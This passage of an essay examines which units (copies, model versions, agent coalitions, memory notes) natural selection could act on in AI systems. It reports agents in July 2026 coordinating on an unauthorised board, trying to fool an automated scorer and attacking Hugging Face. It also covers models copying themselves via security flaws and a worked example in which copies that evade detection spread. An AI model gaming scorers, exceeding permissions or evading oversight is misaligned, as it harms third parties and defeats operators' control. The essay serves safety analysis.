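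This changes what the model learns. For example, suppose instances work in random pairs and half the instances help their partner. Each helper loses 1 point and its partner gains 3.

| Rule | Average reward for helping | Average reward for not helping |
|---|---|---|
| Each instance receives its own points | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both instances receive the pair's total | 3 | 1 |

Training discourages helping under the first rule and encourages it under the second. Under the second rule, both members of a pair always get the same reward, so neither can get more by exploiting the other. Rewards differ only between pairs, and in that sense training reinforces the pair as a whole.

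When only one member of a pair helps, both receive 2 points, so the idle instance gets as much credit as the helper. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* notes that this makes learning less efficient, but that developers may have no alternative if they can't work out which instance deserves the credit.

The set need not match any physical boundary. In another of that essay's examples, one model plays the red, blue and green sides of a game within a single context, and training credits red's moves only with red's reward. Red's moves then form one set, even though they share weights and text with the other colours' moves. This separation can be incomplete, because training may also shape the internal computation shared by all three colours in ways that help each of them.

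Shared reward thus produces cooperation with little conflict, which largely meets Queller and Strassmann's test, but it doesn't give the set any offspring. Training changes the one file of weights, and the developer then draws new pairs from it, which descend from no particular pair. It is as if all the biofilms in a pond released cells into the water, with the successful ones releasing more, and every new film formed from the mixture. For sets to have offspring, a developer would have to keep several standing teams, let each develop its own adapters and memory, and copy the best teams whole.

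### The agents of July 2026

A much larger group formed without permission in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

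Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that before she joined the investigation, she thought the agents might be helpers started by one parent. They turned out to be completely separate agents that had found one another. They ran on more than one OpenAI model, so they were not all copies of the same model.

The agents cooperated extensively. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and the recipients often delegated parts of their work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest.

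Several causes could explain this without any history of selection among groups. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they all stood to gain from a general way to fool the automated scorer. The volunteers for risky experiments often had little to lose, since they were near the end of their runs or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes the conclusion one of them reached: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In Hamilton's rule, that makes the cost *c* very small. Training also contributed. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the model that did most of the work had been trained by OpenAI to collaborate with other agents. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* quotes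 the company as listing "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes.

The group therefore cooperated well, though METR also found conflicts and failures of coordination. But it grew by recruiting agents that OpenAI had launched, not by producing its own members. A board that began about five hours before the main one attracted far less use, and that difference in success was also a difference in recruitment.

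Two episodes look more like descent. In one, about ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. The founder gave it a file of findings, and it became the coordinator. Axios calls it a successor. But OpenAI had started the new agent, and it joined the existing group, so the group changed its leader without producing a new group.

The other episode spans several weeks. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack* that agents had been using the same software service to leave notes for one another during training since May. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July, and agents began a new board on July 8. The July group would descend from the earlier one if old notes had survived the rebuild and guided it, or if training had rewarded the runs that used the notes, which would have strengthened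 the habit in the weights. Neither link has been established. The same models may have found a similar solution twice, just as similar personas can arise separately from the same weights.

The board gave the group a memory that could outlast its members, and some agents arranged for information to reach it after their own runs had ended. But many runs stopped early on July 12, including those of every central coordinator METR identified in the attack, and activity had dropped sharply by the end of July 13, the last day METR studied. On this evidence, the agents acted together but left no known successor group. New agents that started from the board's files and adopted its working rules would be evidence of a successor, especially if they differed from groups that had started without those files.

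### From interactor to unit of selection

A coalition is an interactor if its performance as a whole affects what gets copied. It becomes a unit of selection when its success leads to more coalitions that inherit whatever made it successful. Whether an interactor is also a unit of selection can depend entirely on what an operator does after judging the results.

Suppose an operator runs ten coalitions, and five of them have a rule in their shared memory that a second instance must check every result. Those five do best, and she closes the others. If she then duplicates each of the five along with its memory, all ten resulting coalitions have the rule. If she instead picks the best instances from the five, clears their memories and groups them into ten new coalitions, none has it. The five coalitions performed equally well as interactors in both cases, but they had offspring that resembled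 them only in the first.

Selection inside the coalition can still undermine this. Suppose two instances in a coalition of ten skip the checks, and their successors inherit the habit. Duplicating the whole coalition preserves the 20% share of shirkers, and that share will rise if they use the time they save to fork themselves. If the operator instead founds each new coalition from one randomly chosen instance plus the memory, about four in five will start with no shirkers, and one in five will consist entirely of them. The coalitions of shirkers will probably perform badly, and she can close them. Using a single founder thus moves the variation from within coalitions to between them, where she can select on it. Controlling which instances may fork would also help.

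Routinely archiving whole teams and reopening the ones that did well would be enough to start this, even if she didn't think of coalitions as individuals.

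## How to tell which unit selection is acting on

When an operator duplicates her best coalitions, one observer might say she has selected coalitions, and another that she has selected instances, some of which did well because of the other instances in their coalitions. These observers may disagree only about words.

### Two descriptions of the same successors

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, show that individualist and multi-level descriptions of selection can be exact translations of each other. Suppose some instances are helpers, which write useful notes in a shared memory, and the rest only read. Helping takes time, so a helper leaves fewer successors than a non-helper in the same coalition. But every instance leaves more successors when more of the others in its coalition are helpers.

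| Coalition | Successors per helper | Successors per non-helper | Total successors | Helpers' share before | Helpers' share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One helper in four | 1 | 2 | 7 | 25% | 14% |
| Three helpers in four | 4 | 5 | 17 | 75% | 71% |

An individual account uses only the number of successors each instance leaves, and treats the other members of its coalition as part of its surroundings. Across both coalitions, the average helper leaves 3.25 successors and the average non-helper 2.75, so helpers spread. A group account uses each coalition's total successors and the share of helpers within it. That share falls in both coalitions, but the coalition with more helpers leaves many more successors. On either account, helpers go from half of the population to 13 out of 24, or 54%.

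In general, let a coalition of *n* instances contain *i* helpers. Let α*ᵢ* be the number of successors per helper and β*ᵢ* the number per non-helper. The coalition's total, π*ᵢ*, and the helpers' share of it, φ*ᵢ*, are

$$\pi_i = i\alpha_i+(n-i)\beta_i, \qquad \phi_i=\frac{i\alpha_i}{\pi_i}$$

and the same equations also run backwards:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\phi_i\pi_i}{i}, \qquad \beta_i=\frac{(1-\phi_i)\pi_i}{n-i}$$

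The two accounts contain the same information, so we can't choose between them by counting successors. This is the best argument for treating the choice of level as a convention.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching between the accounts, because each makes some facts easier to see. One of their examples is a parasitic fluke whose larvae enter an ant as a group. One larva may settle in the ant's brain and die there. This makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it along with the other larvae. In their simplified model, three parasites meet in a snail, each doubles, and all six then enter one ant. If only one of the three has the self-sacrificing trait, it leaves one surviving offspring on average, compared with 0.2 for a parasite in a group without the trait. The trait can therefore spread when it is rare, and we can see why without giving groups any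 fitness, even though this looks like a clear case of selection between groups.

The translation may not work for populations without separate groups. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, argues that altruism can also evolve where each individual interacts only with its own neighbours, and that such populations are not properly described in terms of several levels. If each AI instance reads the notes of four others, and those four each read a different four, there may be no separate coalitions to calculate totals for.

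A more basic objection comes from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who defended group selection in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. They accept that an individual-level account can predict the right numbers, but hold that only a multilevel account describes what causes them. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith deliberately set causes aside, so their equations don't answer this objection.

### Causes and by-products

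Samir Okasha, who showed how far the two measures of group fitness can diverge, has also examined cases where success at one level is a by-product of selection at another. Herds of deer provide a simple example:

1. Fast deer escape from wolves more often than slow deer do.
2. Herds with many fast deer therefore grow faster than herds with few.
3. A slow deer that joins a fast herd is still slow, and the wolves still catch it.
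4. So the herd's average speed makes no difference to any deer, and selection is acting on deer alone.

The herds' speed and growth are correlated, and a group-level account of them could be accurate. But it would lead to a wrong prediction about what happens if a deer changes herds. This is the best argument that there is a fact about which level selection acts on, and that in some cases only one level causes the change.

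The helpers differ from the deer because moving an instance to another coalition changes its success. Someone who favours group selection will take this as evidence of selection between coalitions, but a supporter of individual selection can reply that an instance's companions are part of its surroundings. They would agree about what happens when the instance moves and differ only in how they describe it.

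In *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat argues that some levels of selection are genuine and others arbitrary, and uses the idea of a functional unit to tell them apart. But in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, Bourrat (2024) also argues that selection at one level can't be fully independent of selection at another, since both ultimately concern the same things. For example, the 17 successors of the more helpful coalition are also the successors of its four members.

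### Several units at once

A third position is that the question has more than one right answer because "unit of selection" has more than one meaning. *Multilevel selection theory informs context-dependent mycorrhizal functioning* describes 2023 work by Suárez and Lloyd, who separate three roles: whatever gets copied or reproduced, the interactor, and whatever shows the adaptation that selection has built. Different things can fill these roles. In the fungi that live in plant roots and trade nutrients with them, it is unclear whether any single thing fills all three.

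In AI systems too, different units could easily fill these roles. A memory entry with a rule about checking results might be what gets copied, a coalition of instances might be what succeeds or fails, and the adaptation might be a way of working that no single instance has.

Each role needs its own test, or this view risks making every answer correct. A coalition without offspring, for example, can pass the test for an interactor but fail the test for a bearer of heritable success.

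An investigation should establish which entities produced which successors, and what would have happened if an operator had moved an instance or deleted a memory. These are questions of fact, whereas whether to attribute the effect of having good partners to the instance or to the coalition is partly a matter of convention.

### A procedure in four steps

The observer needs to record a separate **parent–offspring map** for each candidate unit: instances, files of weights, coalitions, and pieces such as adapters and notes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records for system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. These records would cover most of what an instance can pass on, but the observer would also have to record which coalition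 each instance came from. If no coalition on the map has founded another, coalitions are not yet reproducing, however well some perform.

**Measure resemblance at each level.** A common measure is the slope of offspring on parents:

$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{parent's trait},\ \text{offspring's trait})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{parent's trait})}$$

A slope of 1 means offspring keep all of their parents' differences, and a slope of 0 means they keep none. If three parents score 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and their offspring score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the slope is 0.5. For coalitions, the observer compares each new coalition with the one that founded it.

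Resemblance can also come from shared surroundings. Two instances may both start few helpers because the same software caps the number. Biologists test for this by moving eggs or young between nests to see whether they grow up like their parents or their foster parents. An operator can do the same by running A's successor in B's software and B's successor in A's.

**Measuring how differences at each level affect copying helps show which unit selection is acting on.** Comparing coalitions with one another isn't enough. Suppose eight of the ten instances in one coalition check their work carefully, and two of the ten in another do. The table shows how many successors each instance leaves under two different causes of success.

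| | An instance's own habit decides | The coalition's shared memory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Careful instance, careful coalition | 3 | 2.6 |
| Careless instance, careful coalition | 1 | 2.6 |
| Careful instance, careless coalition | 3 | 1.4 |
| Careless instance, careless coalition | 1 | 1.4 |
| Average in the careful coalition | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Average in the careless coalition | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The coalition averages are identical in the two columns, so the two cases can be distinguished only by comparing careful and careless instances within the same coalition. If an instance's own habit determines its success, the coalitions are like the herds of deer, and the difference in their success is a by-product.

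**An intervention can show which differences still predict success.** Even a comparison within coalitions can mislead, because the operator may have given careful instances easier jobs. She can rule this out by disconnecting the shared memory in a randomly chosen half of the coalitions. If both kinds then leave 1.2 successors per instance, the memory caused the difference between them. If they leave 1.6 and 0.4, both kinds do worse without the memory, but the gap of 1.2 remains. The memory then helps every instance work but doesn't explain why some coalitions do better than others.

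If the memory does explain it, the operator can test whether the unit is the coalition or a piece of its memory by copying only the checking rule into some randomly chosen careless coalitions. If they all catch up, the rule works regardless of which coalition has it, and it makes sense to track the rule. If the rule helps only a coalition that also has the original members and their division of labour, the coalition is the better candidate.

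*Multi-level selection of the individual organism* (Michod 2022) discusses a related idea from biology, counterfactual fitness, as a way of dividing selection between levels according to its causes. Counterfactual fitness is how well a cell in a group would do if it lived alone. If a cell would leave three descendants alone but leaves five in the group, the group accounts for the other two. Biologists usually have to estimate how the cell would do alone, since it can't live both ways at once. An AI operator can measure the equivalent for an instance by forking it and running one branch inside the coalition and the other outside.

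The unit of selection can differ from trait to trait, and it can change over time. If an operator stops duplicating whole coalitions and starts forking her favourite instances, selection will act on a different unit even though the systems are the same.

### What each answer predicts about conflict

Selection over many generations tends to favour traits that help the unit it acts on, sometimes at the expense of other things, so we should expect a different pattern of conflict depending on which unit that is.

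| If selection acts mainly on | Cooperation should appear | Conflict should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Where helping also benefits the helper | Between A1 and A2, over which of them gets forked |
| Lineages | Among all copies of one file, some of which may accept deletion | Between models that compete for the same users or computing power |
| Coalitions | Among members, even if their weights are unrelated | Between rival coalitions, and with members that shirk |
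| Pieces | Between a piece and its carrier, while they can spread only together | Between a piece and its carriers once it can spread without them, and between pieces that want the same place |

If copies compete, A1 might claim credit for A2's work or keep a useful note to itself. If lineages compete, A1 would gain nothing from this, but both instances might rate their own model's work above another model's. An instance that accepts its own deletion but resists the replacement of its weights would also fit selection on lineages better than selection on copies.

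The last row depends on how the piece spreads. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) models something similar at the origin of life. In this model, the first cell-like compartments had no genes. Replicators then lived inside them as selfish elements, selected only for how fast they copied themselves. They became partners when their copying was tied to the division of the compartment, which limited selection for the highest copying rate. An adapter that an operator copies only together with its instance is in a similar position to these partners, but a note that instances copy into other folders is not, because it can spread without the instance being copied.

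*Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* (Stencel, 2026) distinguishes individuals whose parts necessarily have a common interest from those whose parts have one only contingently. A file whose layers people only ever copy together seems close to the necessary kind. A coalition seems closer to the contingent kind, because the operator can start forking its members separately at any time, which would make them competitors.

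Conflict alone is weak evidence of which unit selection has acted on. Models learn from human writing, which is full of rivalry and loyalty, and training can reward either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated across different models, but there is no sign that they descended from successful earlier coalitions. The predictions are more useful for a population with a recorded history, where an observer can check whether a pattern strengthens over generations.

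### Does selection act on AI systems yet?

Hendrycks began the recent debate in 2023 with an argument that has two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures and takes decisions away from developers.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

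He gives the example of companies that tell their agents not to get caught breaking the law, rather than not to break it. Those agents have more options, so they will generally do better than agents with stricter limits. Making some AIs safe would not be enough, because other developers would build less altruistic AIs that outcompete the safe ones. He also expects AI generations to pass far more quickly than human ones.

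The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection produces selfishness only under some conditions. People bred dogs to be friendly, for example, whereas wolves evolved without human control. They consider AI systems domesticated, like dogs, because companies, regulators and customers all favour obedient and helpful ones. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be gravely dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

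*Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, continued the dispute. In it, Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control. They point out that digital organisms have evolved cheating and parasitism even in very simple ecosystems. One such ecosystem is Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

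Müller and colleagues reject the comparison with farm animals. Breeders mostly chose traits, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, that had little effect on whether people could control the animal. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in ability that lets people stay in control. And once anyone can download and modify a model, thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors affect which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this is more like ecology than husbandry.

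In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his *PNAS* commentary, Boudry replies that selection by many people acting separately is still breeding. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, and their different tastes produced different breeds. He argues that if criminals breed an AI for fraud, the harm comes from what the criminals want. He also denies that ability brings a wish to dominate, since chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

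In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite themselves. The system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version. Müller and colleagues presented it as a sign that AI is moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry counts it as breeding because people chose the coding tests, and an agent's results on them largely determine whether it produces offspring.

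Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered on 2 July. Their main points are these:

- The possible harm includes the collapse of human society, so regulators shouldn't wait for certainty.
- Breeding can go wrong because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures.
- Deception gives an AI leverage over people, which may help it gain the ability to reproduce with heritable variation.
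- In recent experiments, AI systems have copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and models have copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security weaknesses.

They accept that the self-copying in these experiments did not result from evolution, but say it makes a move to an ecosystem possible.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its success at deception doesn't affect its future spread.

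That last argument is right about running copies of a model but doubtful about versions of a model. A running copy of a frozen model leaves no more descendants if it deceives a user. But developers choose between versions, and one that misleads its evaluators may survive when a more honest one would not. Boudry answers that companies retrain models against deception when they find it, so deception makes a model less likely to survive. This covers only the deception they find, which is why the reply's point about tests matters.

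Both sides accept that selection under human control meets Lewontin's conditions. "Breeder" and "ecosystem" describe who or what does the selecting, and we can't tell from either term whether selection acts on copies, files, coalitions or pieces. On the evidence from both sides, Boudry has the better case about the present, since people still control most of the copying. The self-copying experiments are a good reason not to rely on that continuing, and Boudry too supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

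### Two million models and their family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides the largest map of descent so far. It uses records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers usually name the model they started from. One family begins with a base model from IBM and has 147 members in five generations. The base model has 18 children. Five are fine-tuned and thirteen are quantised, which means they store the same weights with less precision to save space. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

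Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models by comparing their metadata, short structured texts that list things such as a model's licence, languages and task. They turned each text into a list of word frequencies, with more weight on rarer words, and measured how closely pairs of lists matched. They repeated the analysis with the longer descriptions known as model cards, and with a count of the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did in every analysis.

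But siblings were more alike than parents and children, which is not what random copying errors would produce. Suppose each model has many yes-or-no traits, and each child changes a random fifth of them. A child matches its parent on 80% of traits. Two siblings match wherever both kept the parent's value or both changed it:

$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$$

Suppose each child differs from its parent on a fifth of its traits, and each trait has two possible values. If each child changes a random fifth, siblings should match on only 68% of traits. If every child changes the same fifth, siblings match on all traits but still match their parent on only 80%. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes between parent and child are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

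Individual traits support this. Licences changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, usually to more permissive ones. A single ordering of the twenty most common licences accounts for 84% of these changes. Tasks changed in 23% of cases. Fine-tuned models also supported fewer languages than their parents and drifted towards English. Their model cards were on average about half as long as their parents'.

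Sibling models do have similar metadata, but the similarity is hard to interpret because metadata is not part of a model's weights. A developer can change the licence without changing any weights. Siblings' metadata may also be similar because the same software wrote their descriptions, or because it lists the same parent.

These trends are also easy to mistake for selection. If every developer who fine-tunes a model drops most of its languages, the average model will support fewer languages even if all models have the same number of children. In Price's equation, that change falls entirely under the transmission term. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures are behind the trends, but such pressures may influence what developers change in a child without affecting which models get children.

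To test for selection, researchers could compare models of the same family and age and check whether those with a given trait go on to have more children. Age matters because an older model has had more time to accumulate children. The comparison would also need to control for reputation, since developers may choose a well-known company's model whatever its traits. The study left merges out of its analysis of resemblance, so it doesn't measure how closely a merged model resembles its several parents.

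Better evidence that inherited differences affect copying comes from systems that people built to work this way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's code affects its test results, those results affect how often it reproduces, and its offspring begin with its code, so all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. The unit is the agent's program, because the program varies and passes on its changes. Abrantes and colleagues kept an archive of merged models, which is another case, with whole sets of weights as the unit. These results show that selection can act on AI systems when people arrange it, but not how strongly it acts among models that people copy freely.

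### What developers select now

When a company retires a chatbot, it retires a file of weights and every copy that runs on it. Copies of a frozen file don't pass on any differences between them, so the unit of selection here is the version. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, the unit is a branch of a lineage.

Fine-tuning is mostly a way of changing a file, so it is largely a form of transmission. Selection happens when a developer trains several candidates and keeps the best. If she keeps a model but swaps its adapter, she has selected a piece. If she archives a successful team with its memory and starts new teams from it, she has selected a coalition. One company can do all of these in a week, and they can conflict. For example, an adapter that scores well in every test when used alone may make a team work badly together.

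Deciding whether to keep a model also raises the problem of fitness without offspring. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses a computer simulation to show that Darwinian evolution can continue among things that never reproduce, if they change their surroundings in ways that affect what survives. In the simulation, things that changed their surroundings strongly could overcome competitors' advantage in persistence. An AI model might do something similar if its users build their tools and habits around it, making it harder to retire. The simulation doesn't show that this happens with AI models, but it suggests that a study of which models survive should record how much users depend on them as well as how well they perform.

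### If copying left human hands

If instances could find computing power and start copies of themselves without permission, an instance's behaviour would affect how many successors it leaves. The individual instance could then become the unit of selection, but only if it passed on more than the weights, such as its notes or an adapter trained on its own experience.

Operators' attempts to control AI copies would also select among them. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary copies. Each day, fifty new copies appear for every hundred, and operators delete sixty, so the population shrinks by 10% a day. Another ten copies multiply at the same rate but carry a note on how to avoid detection, which they pass on to new copies. Operators delete only forty per hundred of these, so their number grows by 10% a day. After thirty days, there are about 42 ordinary copies and 174 evasive ones. The operators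 have removed most of the original population and made evasion the most common trait.

Müller and colleagues want to prevent this by keeping the reproduction of AI systems under central human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think this control must be absolute and complete. If control fails, Boudry expects a continuing contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which have evolved together for decades without a catastrophe. That precedent is helpful for simple programs but weaker for capable agents, because computer viruses can't plan around a new defence.

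Rana and Singh propose that developers check for a complete evolutionary loop before release. Developers would assess five things: whether a system can start new instances, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, how these can vary, what determines which variants succeed, and what access the system has to the outside world. Rana and Singh would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised, and would require each variant to carry a signature that developers can revoke.

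On one view, the question for safety is whether a system can become a lineage. The answer may depend on which part of the system an auditor tracks. A rule against self-deployment could stop an instance from copying itself to a new server, but it would not stop a note from spreading through shared memory among instances that people were entitled to start.
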